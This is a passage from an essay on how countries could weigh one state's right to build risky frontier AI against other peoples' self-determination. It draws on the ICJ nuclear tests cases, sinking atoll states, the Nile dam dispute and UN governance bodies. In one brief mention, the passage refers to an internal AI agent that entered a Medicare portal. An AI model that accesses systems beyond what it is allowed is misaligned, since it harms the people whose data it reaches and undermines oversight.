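In the note, the ambassador also disputed the danger, arguing that France had tested far less than other nuclear powers, that the Australian mainland was more than 6,000 kilometers from the site, and that five reports by Australia's own radiation advisers had found no danger to health. The ambassador asked which rule of international law France had broken if Australia was not complaining of actual damage. The Australian prime minister, Gough Whitlam, replied that France should not seek security "at the expense of the welfare and peace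 of mind of other peoples".

### An order that France ignored

France refused to appear in court. It argued that it had accepted the court's jurisdiction only with an exception for disputes about national defense.

On June 22, 1973, in *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)*, the International Court of Justice voted 8 to 6 for an interim order telling France to avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australian territory while the case continued. New Zealand obtained a similar order. The court acted because the evidence did "not exclude the possibility" of irreparable damage, and it did not require Australia to prove that the tests had harmed anyone. A 2% chance of catastrophe would easily meet that standard. But the order was temporary and left open whether Australia was right and whether the court could hear the case. The judges also declined to protect the other rights Australia had claimed,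 such as freedom from interference with its ships and aircraft on the high seas.

Since France did not take part, the fullest defense of its position is the *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Ignacio-Pinto* (1973). Ignacio-Pinto opposed nuclear testing himself, but he asked why Australia's right should rank above the "identical right" of France. This reverses the symmetry objection, because if both countries are equally sovereign, neither may forbid the other anything, and the one already testing can continue. Like Belmar, Australia needed the extra premise that one people's right does not include permission to damage another's.

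Ignacio-Pinto also thought that international law provided only for reparation after proven damage. He warned that a ban on risky activities on a state's own territory would let any state intervene preventively in the affairs of others. This worry is serious for ordinary risks but much weaker for catastrophic ones.

His last point was that Australia had allowed Britain to test nuclear weapons at Maralinga, in South Australia. Australia could answer that it had consented to those tests, and that it was now claiming the same right to consent or refuse. That answer was weaker because its government had not first asked the Aboriginal people whose land the tests contaminated. France's position had a similar weakness, because the people living nearest to Mururoa were Polynesians, and decisions made in Paris gave them little self-rule. The UN put French Polynesia back on its list of non-self-governing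 territories in 2013.

### A case that ended with a promise

France disregarded the order and carried out 12 more tests in 1973 and 1974. During 1974, however, French officials announced that they would stop testing in the atmosphere after that year's series. The ICJ treated these public statements as a binding undertaking. On December 20, 1974, it held by 9 votes to 6 that Australia had got what it wanted, so there was no longer a dispute to decide. New Zealand's case ended the same way. The court never decided whether Australia had a right to determine its people's exposure to fallout.

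In their *Joint Dissenting Opinion*, four of the dissenters (Onyeama, Dillard and colleagues, 1974) protested that the judgment had rewritten Australia's case. Australia had asked the court to declare the tests illegal and to order France to stop them, and it had called the declaration its main request. The 12 recent tests were still in dispute, and a declaration might have helped Australia claim compensation for them later. Australia also could not sue again, because France had meanwhile withdrawn from the agreements that might have given the court jurisdiction.

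The promise was also narrow. France tested underground in Polynesia until 1996, and when New Zealand tried to reopen its case in 1995, the court found that the 1974 judgment had concerned only atmospheric tests. Arden could similarly promise not to train one system and then build another by a different method.

Underground testing let France keep its weapons program while greatly reducing the fallout, and the dispute would have been far harder to end without that option. Nobody knows whether frontier AI could similarly be designed to give Arden most of what it wants without endangering others.

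Belmar might not get as far in court as Australia did. Neither the United States nor China accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction, so a country harmed by their AI projects would need a specific treaty or their agreement to sue them there. Both governments also treat AI as a matter of national security, which was France's reason for refusing to take part in Australia's case.

### Islands that may disappear

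*Climate Change Inundation and Atoll Island States* (Willcox, 2015) examines the future of Kiribati, Tuvalu and the Maldives, which together had just over 500,000 inhabitants at the time. Most of their land lies only a meter or two above the sea. If it becomes uninhabitable, the islanders may lose both their homes and the place where they govern themselves.

In *Territory Lost* (2015), the philosophers Dietrich and Wündisch distinguish losing a land right from losing a territorial right. A land right lets an owner use a field and keep others off it, while a territorial right lets a people make and enforce laws in a region. The owner of a flooded farm can use compensation to buy another farm, but a people can't buy another country, because there is no vacant territory and states no longer treat their territory as something to sell.

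They argue that territorial rights exist because a people needs territory to govern itself, so whoever destroys that territory harms its self-determination. If the harm was unjustified, those responsible owe compensation, which should restore the interest that the right protected. Only other territory can restore self-determination here, so those responsible may have to give up some of their own.

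Dietrich and Wündisch compare the islanders to citizens who could not vote because officials failed to deliver the ballot boxes. They argue that the state should give such citizens another chance to vote rather than money. The philosophers even deny that a people may insist on money if it prefers money to territory. This is hard to reconcile with their view that a people may give up independence and join a larger state.

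Dietrich and Wündisch defend asking polluters for territory, even though a defeated aggressor usually keeps its own. They argue that an invaded people can get its country back when the war ends, while a people whose islands are submerged cannot. On their account, the claim depends on what kind of good was lost and whether the loss is permanent, not on how wicked the act was.

They excuse emitters who could not have known about climate change until about 1990, when official international warnings had become clear, and they accept emissions that people need for subsistence as justified. Developers of frontier AI would find it hard to plead ignorance after their own public warnings.

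Dietrich and Wündisch propose choosing the replacement territory through a negative auction, in which sellers usually compete to ask the lowest price. However, they concede that people would probably already live there. If those people had no say, they would lose their territory much as the islanders lost theirs to the flood.

An individualist would look after each islander separately. The philosopher Mathias Risse holds that humanity owns the earth in common, so people who can no longer live where they are have a right to move elsewhere and become full members of another country. Dietrich and Wündisch object that this meets the islanders' basic needs without replacing what the emitters destroyed. Even if every Tuvaluan were safe and employed in Auckland, Tuvalu would no longer govern itself.

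For AI, compensation in kind is most useful when one country has become dependent on another's companies. If Arden's companies had wrongly left Belmar unable to run its own benefits system, paying each citizen would not restore that ability, but giving Belmar a working copy of the software and training its officials might.

### A grave, foreseeable, external threat

Willcox also thinks that plans for individual islanders to migrate overlook their collective independence. She argues that the populations of atoll states are peoples with a right to self-determination, and that the process making their islands uninhabitable is a "grave, foreseeable, external threat" to that right.

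The threat is grave, and climate scientists consider it at least 99% certain that seas will keep rising for centuries. How soon an island will become uninhabitable is less certain. Reefs can grow, and islanders raise their houses and build seawalls, though the concrete barriers around Malé, the capital of the Maldives, cost $4,000 a meter and required Japanese funding. The threat is external because small island developing states emit only about 1.5% as much greenhouse gas as industrialized states. But Willcox stresses that poverty and weak infrastructure make the damage worse, so the cause is not entirely external.

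Arden's project would also pose a grave and external threat. Arden's assessors put the chance of catastrophe at 2%, so the threat is foreseeable only if that word covers known possibilities as well as near-certainties. Belmar would have to argue that it does.

Willcox takes three options for the islanders from the Friendly Relations Declaration. They could re-establish a state on other land, choose a different political status (perhaps as a state without territory), or associate or merge with an existing state. Tuvalu has tried to keep its statehood while preparing for some of its people to leave. Under a treaty in force since 2024, Australia recognizes that Tuvalu will remain a state despite rising seas, and offers residence to up to 280 Tuvaluans a year. In return, Tuvalu must get Australia's agreement for any security arrangement with another country. Pettit would probably ask how freely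 a people can refuse such terms when its land is at risk.

### What the court said in 2025

The UN General Assembly asked the ICJ what states owe one another over climate change, and the court answered in an advisory opinion on July 23, 2025. It held that states must prevent significant harm to the climate system, and that a state that breaches this duty commits a wrongful act. That state may have to end the breach, and to make reparation if the link between its act and the injury is direct and certain enough. The court did not decide whether any country had breached its duties.

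The court said much less about self-determination. In paragraph 357, it noted that rising seas could displace populations and affect states' territorial integrity and control over natural resources. Because these principles are closely connected with self-determination, the court reasoned, "sea level rise is not without consequences for the exercise of this right". It did not hold that causing the seas to rise breaches the right. The lawyer Dave-Inder Comar points out in *The ICJ's Historic Nod to Self-Determination and Climate Change Impacts* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025) that self-determination is not among the obligations in the court's formal conclusions.

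The judges disagreed about self-determination. Vice President Julia Sebutinde wanted the conclusions to include a duty to protect the self-determination of the most vulnerable states. Judge Peter Tomka would have preferred more caution, because he thought self-determination and statehood depended heavily on territory.

Comar calls the paragraph historic because the court had previously applied the right to colonies and occupied territories. He thinks injured peoples can now bring claims that the right has been breached. That is a prediction about later cases, since the court only acknowledges an effect on the right. The paragraph still helps Belmar a little, because states don't burn coal in order to flood Tuvalu, and the court has therefore accepted that harm no state intended can affect self-determination. But the court based its reasoning on territory, natural resources and displacement,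 whereas dependence on Arden's software would take no land and displace nobody.

### A dam on the Blue Nile

Ethiopia began building the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam near its border with Sudan in 2011, when most Ethiopians had no electricity. Ordinary citizens bought bonds to help pay for it. Ethiopia claims a right to develop by using a river that rises in its territory.

Egypt lies downstream and gets more than 90% of its fresh water from the Nile. Its prime minister, Mostafa Madbouly, called the river a matter of "national security and existential importance", according to The National's *Egypt committed to diplomatic solution on Nile dam dispute with Ethiopia* (2026). Egypt and Sudan also rely on older water-sharing agreements, according to allAfrica's *Long After Ethiopia Completes GERD, Egypt, Sudan Invoke Nile Water Rights* (2026). In 1929 Britain promised Egypt a veto over upstream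 projects in the territories it ruled, and in 1959 Egypt and Sudan divided the river's usable flow between themselves. Ethiopia signed neither agreement and received no share of the water.

Both sides can therefore complain of domination. A veto like the one of 1929 would leave Ethiopia's development dependent on Egypt's goodwill. Now that the dam is in place without binding rules for its operation, Egypt depends on Ethiopia's goodwill. On Pettit's account, Egypt has a complaint even if Ethiopia never holds back more water than it should. Ethiopia's objection to the old agreements also resembles the worry that limits on AI would protect the countries that developed it first.

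The two countries could at least bargain over quantities. The reservoir holds about 74 billion cubic meters, roughly one and a half times what the Blue Nile carries into Sudan in an average year. Filling it evenly over five years would hold back about 30% of that flow each year, and over ten years about 15%. Slower filling would protect Egypt better but delay some of Ethiopia's electricity.

In March 2015 the leaders of Ethiopia, Egypt and Sudan signed a declaration of ten principles in Khartoum. Ethiopia agreed to take appropriate measures to avoid significant harm downstream, and Egypt accepted that all three countries were entitled to equitable and reasonable use of the water. They also promised to agree on rules for filling and operating the dam. But they could bring in a mediator only if all three asked for one, and Ethiopia did not have to stop building while they talked.

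They never agreed on the rules. Ethiopia stayed away from the final round of American-sponsored talks in February 2020 and began filling the reservoir that July. Later African Union mediation also failed. Fifteen years of talks had achieved nothing when an American envoy offered to mediate again, according to Africa Intelligence's *Trump envoy offers new mediation on Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam* (2026).

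Ethiopia opened the dam in September 2025, and the two sides have barely changed their positions since. Egypt's water minister, Hani Sewilam, said Egypt had exhausted every path of negotiation (Egypt Independent's *Egypt reveals what happened behind closed doors with GERD negotiations* (2026)). A few days later, President Abdel Fattah El-Sisi rejected any fait accompli that threatened Egypt's water, while Ethiopia called for cooperation over shared rivers (allAfrica's *Ethiopia Calls for Hydro-Diplomacy On Shared Rivers* (2026)). On November 2, 2026, Egypt and Sudan again demanded a binding agreement.

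At the end of that month, Egypt's foreign minister disclosed that Somalia had tried to mediate, according to allAfrica's *Egypt Reveals Somalia's Failed Mediation Effort in Dispute With Ethiopia* (2026). Somalia's proposal reportedly included access for landlocked Ethiopia to a port south of Mogadishu. Young's neighbors might make this kind of bargain across several issues, but the minister said Ethiopia turned it down.

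Before their 1973 talks in Paris, Australia persuaded France not to conduct nuclear tests while they negotiated. Egypt never obtained a similar pause in construction of Ethiopia's dam, so delay favored Ethiopia, and Egypt now has to bargain over a dam that already exists. An agreement could still help Egypt by obliging Ethiopia to release more water in a drought. Belmar could likewise renegotiate its dependence after Arden's system was running, but it could not undo a catastrophe by negotiating.

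### Where the comparisons fail

Scientists can measure fallout and river water, but no instrument measures the chance that an AI system will destroy a society. Australia could report that French tests had produced about 75% of the long-lived fission products then in the southern hemisphere's atmosphere, and Egypt can gauge the Nile at Aswan. Even good measurements don't always settle a dispute. France used Australia's own figures to argue that the fallout was harmless, and the two countries still disagreed about whether a small dose that nobody had consented to was a wrong.

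By the time France moved its nuclear tests to the Pacific, other countries had exploded hundreds of nuclear devices, and doctors had studied the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The UN had had a scientific committee on radiation since 1955, with France and Australia as members. The UN's panel on AI has a similar task but no past catastrophe to study. The lack of a precedent is weak evidence of safety when the systems are new, and a people that waited for one might not survive it, though some would say that without one Belmar's fear is speculative.

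Responsibility is easier to assign for AI than for rising seas. Billions of people have burned fossil fuels, and a court would struggle to connect one country's emissions to one flooded island. Only a few companies in two countries build most frontier AI, so in this respect Arden is more like France or Ethiopia.

The cases also differ in who bears the danger. Parisians received far less fallout than Polynesians did, and Ethiopian farmers don't depend on the water that reaches Egypt. An AI catastrophe, however, would kill Arden's own citizens along with everyone else. This gives Arden a reason for caution that France lacked, but it could also make Arden too confident, because a government that risks its own people's lives may sincerely believe the risk is worth taking.

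The earlier cases differ most from AI risk in what could happen after the harm. Australia might have claimed damages, Tuvaluans may find another home, and the 2015 principles provide for talks about compensation if the dam causes significant harm. Ignacio-Pinto could tell Australia to wait for the damage and then ask for reparation, but after a worldwide catastrophe there would be no claimant, defendant or court.

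## Rules and bodies for deciding between clashing claims

Anyone deciding between Arden and Belmar would need to know whether both can be right, which rule to apply, and whether any existing body could apply it.

### Do the two rights really conflict?

Some philosophers think that rights, properly described, never conflict. On this view, called specificationism, a right already contains its limits, much as a driving license doesn't include permission to drive on the pavement. Arden's right to self-determination would then never have covered a project that endangers Belmar, so others could stop the project without infringing that right. Hillel Steiner defended a strict version in *An Essay on Rights* (1994), according to which a set of rights is possible only if all the holders could exercise them at the same time. Pettit's sovereign liberties rest on a similar idea.

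Others think both rights are real and someone has to weigh them against each other. Judith Jarvis Thomson distinguished infringing a right (acting against it) from violating it (acting against it without a good enough justification).

If Arden builds the system for no good reason, it acts wrongly on both views and owes Belmar an apology, compensation for any damage and an end to the project. The views differ when Arden has good reasons. In Joel Feinberg's 1978 example, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a locked cabin and burns the absent owner's furniture to stay alive. Almost everyone thinks the hiker may do this but should pay for the furniture afterwards. Those who weigh rights can easily explain the debt, because they hold that the hiker's need outweighed the owner's right without cancelling it. If the owner never had a right against people in mortal danger, it is less clear why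 the hiker owes anything.

Specificationists can define the right so that nobody may break in except to save a life, and anyone who does must pay. This gives the correct answer, but nobody can then tell what the right contains without first weighing the hiker's life against the furniture, which the view was meant to avoid.

Arden is in the hiker's position if its system would prevent a worse one and no agreement could do the same. Under the weighing view, Arden would still owe Belmar an explanation, help with precautions, payment for any losses and continuing work to reduce the remaining risk. It would have reason to express regret, but not to apologize as a wrongdoer would. On the simplest specificationist view, Belmar never had a claim against this project, and Arden would owe it nothing special.

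But weighing has a cost for Belmar too, since enough money or enough cures might outweigh its right.

International law combines the two views. The International Law Commission, a UN body that drafts and codifies rules for states, published articles on state responsibility in 2001. Under these articles, a state may break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The excuse fails if the act seriously impairs another state's essential interest, or if the state helped to create the peril. Even if the excuse succeeds, the state may still have to pay for the damage. Arden would struggle to use this excuse, because Belmar's survival is clearly an essential interest and a country that joins a race helps to create the peril.

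### A liberty to build and a claim to safety

Part of the dispute comes from two meanings of the word "right", which the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished in 1913. A right can be a liberty, meaning that a person has no duty not to do something, or a claim, meaning that someone else owes that person a duty.

Liberties can conflict without anyone doing wrong. Two people who notice a banknote on an empty street are both at liberty to pick it up, and the slower one has no complaint. A claim, however, imposes a duty on someone else. If Belmar has a claim that Arden not endanger it, Arden has a duty not to do so and is not at liberty to build. In the dispute over French nuclear tests, Judge Ignacio-Pinto treated the rights of both France and Australia as liberties, but Australia was asserting a claim.

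Only the holder of a claim can waive it, so Arden's referendum could not release anyone from a duty to Belmar.

Older judgments support both sides. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, about a collision between a French and a Turkish ship, the ICJ's predecessor held that courts may not presume restrictions on the independence of states. On that view, Arden may proceed unless Belmar can find a rule against the project. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, after mines in Albanian waters had killed British sailors, the ICJ held that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. That gives Belmar a claim even if Arden merely allows a company to build the system. But the mines were certain to endanger passing ships, whereas Arden's system will probably harm nobody.

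### Five rules

A court or joint body could settle such disputes by one of several general rules:

- **Equality:** a people may do only what all peoples could do alike.
- **Survival:** one people's survival outranks another's advantage.
- **Waiting:** the less reversible act must wait.
- **Payment:** a people may impose a risk if those exposed to it consent or receive compensation.
- **Negotiation:** both sides must negotiate in good faith before either acts.

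The equality rule follows most directly from the symmetry objection. It doesn't require anyone to put a value on a culture or a cure, and it covers projects that seem harmless one at a time. If each of the 193 UN members independently took a 0.01% risk of catastrophe, the total risk would be 1.9%, almost as high as that of Arden's project.

The rule also forbids things that are safe only because few countries do them. Two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Koltsovo, Russia, hold the only authorized stocks of smallpox virus. If every country kept some, an outbreak would be much more likely, so the rule seems to forbid both laboratories from keeping it. A defender could describe the act differently, as keeping the virus under an international agreement about who may hold it. But Arden could then describe its own act as "building the system if nobody else has", which every people could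 adopt as a policy although only one could ever carry it out. If such descriptions are allowed, the rule could permit any act that can be described in general enough terms.

The survival rule matches what most people believe about individuals and companies. A factory may not raise its profits by running a 2% risk of killing its neighbors. The rule also reflects that Belmar stands to lose much more than Arden would lose by giving up the system.

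Taken strictly, however, this rule would require giving up any benefit to avoid even a one-in-a-billion risk, so it needs a threshold. It works worst when both sides claim that their survival is at stake. In 1996 the ICJ advised the General Assembly on whether international law ever permits the use of nuclear weapons. The judges split seven to seven on the central question, and with the president's casting vote the court said it could not decide whether such use would be lawful in extreme self-defense, when "the very survival of a State would be at stake". Several states racing to build AI could all make that claim, and each could endanger everyone in order to survive.

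The waiting rule keeps both peoples' options open. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that waiting has a value of its own when a decision is irreversible and better information is on the way. Suppose a safe system would be worth 50 and a catastrophe would cost 1,000, on some scale that both countries accept. With a 2% risk, building now has an expected value of:

0.98 × 50 − 0.02 × 1,000 = 29

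Suppose five years of testing would show for certain whether the system was safe, but the delay would reduce its value to 45. Arden would build only if the system turned out to be safe, so waiting would be worth 0.98 × 45 = 44.1. Waiting is better even though building now looks worthwhile. But if Arden learned nothing from the tests and built anyway, the expected value would be only 24.1, and it should have started at once.

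At worst, the waiting rule leads to endless delay. Critics could always ask for one more test while patients died, and rich countries would suffer least. A waiting period therefore needs an end date or a test that Arden could pass.

The payment rule lets useful but harmful activities continue. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged farms and forests in Washington State. Canada paid $350,000, and an arbitration tribunal later awarded another $78,000. In 1941 the tribunal allowed the smelter to keep operating under emission limits, with compensation for any further damage. Consent is even easier to defend than compensation, because a people that accepts a risk in return for a benefit is exercising its self-determination.

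Arden could not afford to compensate people for a risk of catastrophe. Even at $1 million a life, the 163 million expected deaths outside Arden would cost $163 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. Getting everyone's consent would run into the unanimity problem. A compensation rule does more harm where it seems to work, because estimates of the value of a life usually rise with income. Arden could therefore pay less to impose the same danger on poor peoples, and the poorest would find it hardest to refuse the money.

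The negotiation rule does not presume that either side is right. In the 1950s, France planned to divert water from Lake Lanoux, in the Pyrenees, to a power station and return the same amount before the river reached Spain. Spain argued that France needed its prior agreement. An arbitration tribunal rejected this in 1957 because requiring agreement would have let Spain veto the project. It held that France did have to consult Spain in good faith and take its interests into account, which France had done. In 1969 the ICJ added that talks are not meaningful if one side refuses to consider changing its position.

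But Spain got its water back, whereas Belmar might be heard courteously under this rule and still face a 2% chance of extinction. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on hazardous activities have the same weakness. A state must notify those it might harm and wait up to six months for their reply, but if talks fail, it may still approve the project as long as it takes their interests into account.

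### Four variants of Arden

In the original case, Arden has no rival, takes a 2% risk and offers Belmar nothing in return. None of the rules lets it start now. The others could not all do the same, and Arden would be trading their survival for its own advantage. It could also still wait, and it has neither paid nor negotiated. The rules differ more if the facts change:

- **Shared benefits:** the risk is only 0.01%, and every people gets the system free.
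- **Dependence:** there is no risk of catastrophe, but Belmar may come to rely on systems it cannot afford to leave.
- **Rival:** a hostile country is about to finish a system with a 5% risk, and Arden could stop it by finishing its own, with a 2% risk.
- **Catching up:** Arden is poor, several rich countries already run similar systems, and Arden's would add a 2% risk.

| Rule | Shared benefits | Dependence | Rival | Catching up |
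|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | No, if the limit for all projects together is 1% | Yes to selling, no to trapping buyers | No, because the rival can argue the same | No, but the rule binds rich countries too |
| Survival | Yes, but only with a threshold for tiny risks | No answer, unless survival includes self-rule | Unclear, because both plead survival | No, unless the system is needed to prevent mass deaths |
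| Waiting | Wait while tests are still informative | Start with contracts that Belmar can leave | Both wait, but no answer if the rival refuses | Wait, and use tested foreign systems meanwhile |
| Payment | Yes, if the peoples exposed accept the offer | Yes, if Belmar knows the cost of leaving | Perhaps, because others may prefer 2% to 5% | No, because Arden can't pay and others gain little |
| Negotiation | Yes, after real talks | Yes, after talks about exit terms | Talks with the rival too, with a deadline | Talks first, including about access |

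The rules differ least on dependence. Under every rule except the survival rule, Arden may sell its systems only on terms that let the buyers leave. The survival rule gives no clear answer, because Belmar's people would all stay alive.

Consent and the equality rule differ most when Arden has a rival. A people that fears the rival's system might consent to Arden's, although the equality rule would forbid both. Arden also has the strongest reason in this case to exaggerate how close the rival is or how much safer its own design would be. Belmar would need independent evidence on both points before it agreed.

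In the catching-up variant, most of the rules restrain Arden, the poor country, and don't account for what the rich countries have already done. The equality rule is fairer because it counts existing systems toward any common limit. If the total were already too high, the rich countries would have to make their own systems safer, or switch some off, before they could reasonably ask Arden to stop.

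Arden has most of the evidence, so under any of the five rules it would have to disclose that evidence and give others time to examine it. Peoples could also combine the rules. They might use the equality rule to set a limit on catastrophic risk, the waiting rule to decide when a project may start, and the payment rule only for harms that money can repair, while negotiating throughout.

### What the UN offers

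These rules would restrain Arden very little if Arden applied them to itself. Belmar needs reliable information about the project, a hearing, and someone who can stop the work until the hearing is over. Governments do talk about AI. It came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's September 2026 debate, up from five statements in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

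The UN's scientific panel offers information. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) limits the panel to two experts of any one nationality or affiliation and requires one of its two co-chairs to come from a developing country. A country with few experts of its own therefore gets an assessment that neither the US nor China controls. But the panel reviews existing research, so it depends heavily on what companies choose to publish. Its annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel could tell Belmar that nobody can rule out a catastrophe but could not tell Arden to stop. Because its mandate excludes military AI, it would also be of limited use in a dispute about a hostile rival.

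The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which gives Belmar a limited hearing. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first one, in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. UN Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* reported that the secretary-general, António Guterres, told them an experiment was under way on their societies "without a plan, and without consent", which is very close to Belmar's complaint. But the Dialogue lasts at most two days a year, and five-minute speeches from every delegation would have taken more than 13 hours.

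The co-chairs found growing agreement that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. In their summary, excerpted in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they call the UN a "convening platform", which is a modest role. The next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, could matter more, because its co-chairs must hold talks between governments on "common understandings" about priorities. Belmar could use those talks to press for a duty to warn and consult affected countries. The General Assembly may later decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

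On November 24, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to create a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *Guterres presse les États de créer en un an un cadre mondial* (2026). His term ends in December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

Only the Security Council could order a developer state to stop. It would first have to find a threat to the peace under Article 39 of the UN Charter, and any of the five permanent members could veto the order. The United States and China are both permanent members, so each could block an order against its own companies. Belmar could seek one of the ten elected seats, but more than 50 UN members have never held one.

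The council is also poorly prepared. *Aware but Unwired*, a paper from NYU's Center on International Cooperation, says the council lacks regular access to technical experts and has barely worked out how Article 39 applies to AI. The permanent members don't agree enough to create a special body. The paper recommends regular briefings and better use of existing tools, and argues that the council's debates can gradually shape customary law.

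Small countries can take part in those debates. At the September meeting, Liberia's ambassador, Lewis G. Brown II, warned that hesitating now could lead to catastrophe later, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Russia's delegate wanted any talks to be between governments and based on consensus, Xinhua reported. Consensus sounds fair to small countries because each of them could block a common rule, but Arden could block it too and can build without one.

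At the same meeting, Dario Amodei proposed evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier AI and check whether others were keeping their commitments, according to Xinhua. These would be more useful to Belmar, but neither they nor the institution suggested in the Call for Control exists yet. Britain plans to seek a single set of global safety standards when it chairs the G20 in 2027, ABC News reported, though a country of Belmar's size would be unlikely to have a seat there.

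### Agreements outside the UN

The American and Chinese presidents ended their September summit without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, 2026). Their governments did agree to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and to hold talks on risks and benefits (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). They were still developing the channel on November 12, when *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that it would cover serious incidents involving either country's models.

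Such a channel could make everyone safer, for example by preventing one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. But third countries have no part in it, and would learn only what the United States or China chose to tell them. States did better after the Chernobyl disaster. Within five months they adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others of a nuclear accident that could physically affect them. If a similar duty for AI had covered incidents the size of the Medicare breach, Australia would have been entitled to prompt notice of it.

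The Paris declaration of November 9, 2026, comes closer to recognizing affected peoples. A country without frontier AI can join it, as Sierra Leone did. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six signatories and described the text as open to new endorsements. Government.nl's later *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

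Three of the commitments would help Belmar:

- The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of safety evaluations in a shared public collection.
- Developers promised to put shutdown mechanisms in place, including for models that they are still training or using internally.
- Governments recognized that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders".

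The internal models matter because the agent that entered the Medicare portal was an internal model. The wording on liability is the closest any of these processes comes to a right of redress, but governments only recognized a need for clear law and did not create a court or a claims procedure. They also wanted to give AI companies "legal certainty", which might mean limiting what victims can recover.

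OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call, but Google, Meta, the Chinese developers, and the American and Chinese governments did not. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a complaint from the French safety group CeSIA that the declaration lacks enforcement power.

In 2026, Belmar could get some information, several chances to speak and perhaps a friendly government willing to raise its case. But nobody could make Arden wait while an impartial body heard the complaint, as the ICJ tried to do with France in 1973. Young's joint body would need at least the power to impose such a wait.

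### Why a complaint does not justify an attack

If every rule favored Belmar and no institution would act, Belmar might consider bombing Arden's data centers. The UN Charter prohibits force except in self-defense against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorization, and a risky project at home is not an armed attack. Some lawyers think states may also use force against an imminent attack. They often rely on a standard that US Secretary of State Daniel Webster set out in 1841, after British forces destroyed the American steamboat *Caroline*. Webster wrote that the need for self-defense had to be "instant, overwhelming", with no other means available and no time to deliberate. A project that takes years leaves plenty of time. This argument against bombing would be weaker if Arden's own assessors put the risk at 50% and the launch were a day away.

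An attack might also make things worse. In June 1981, Israel bombed a reactor near Baghdad because it believed Iraq would use the reactor to make nuclear weapons. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack and held that Iraq was entitled to redress. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that the bombing led Iraq to start a secret weapons program. Arden might similarly move its work to hidden sites with fewer safety staff.

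Force could also cause a catastrophe. If bombing the data centers reduced the risk of human extinction from 2% to 1%, it would prevent 82 million expected deaths. But if it also had a one-in-ten chance of starting a war that killed a billion people, it would cause 100 million expected deaths.

Belmar has peaceful options. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), by the head of the Future of Life Institute, urged every country to exclude from its market any AI company that cannot meet basic safety requirements. Arden could easily do without Belmar's 4 million customers, but 100 countries of that size would have 400 million. If Arden has broken an obligation to Belmar, the 2001 articles on state responsibility also allow Belmar to suspend some of its own obligations to Arden, for example under a trade agreement, as long as its response is proportionate and involves no force.
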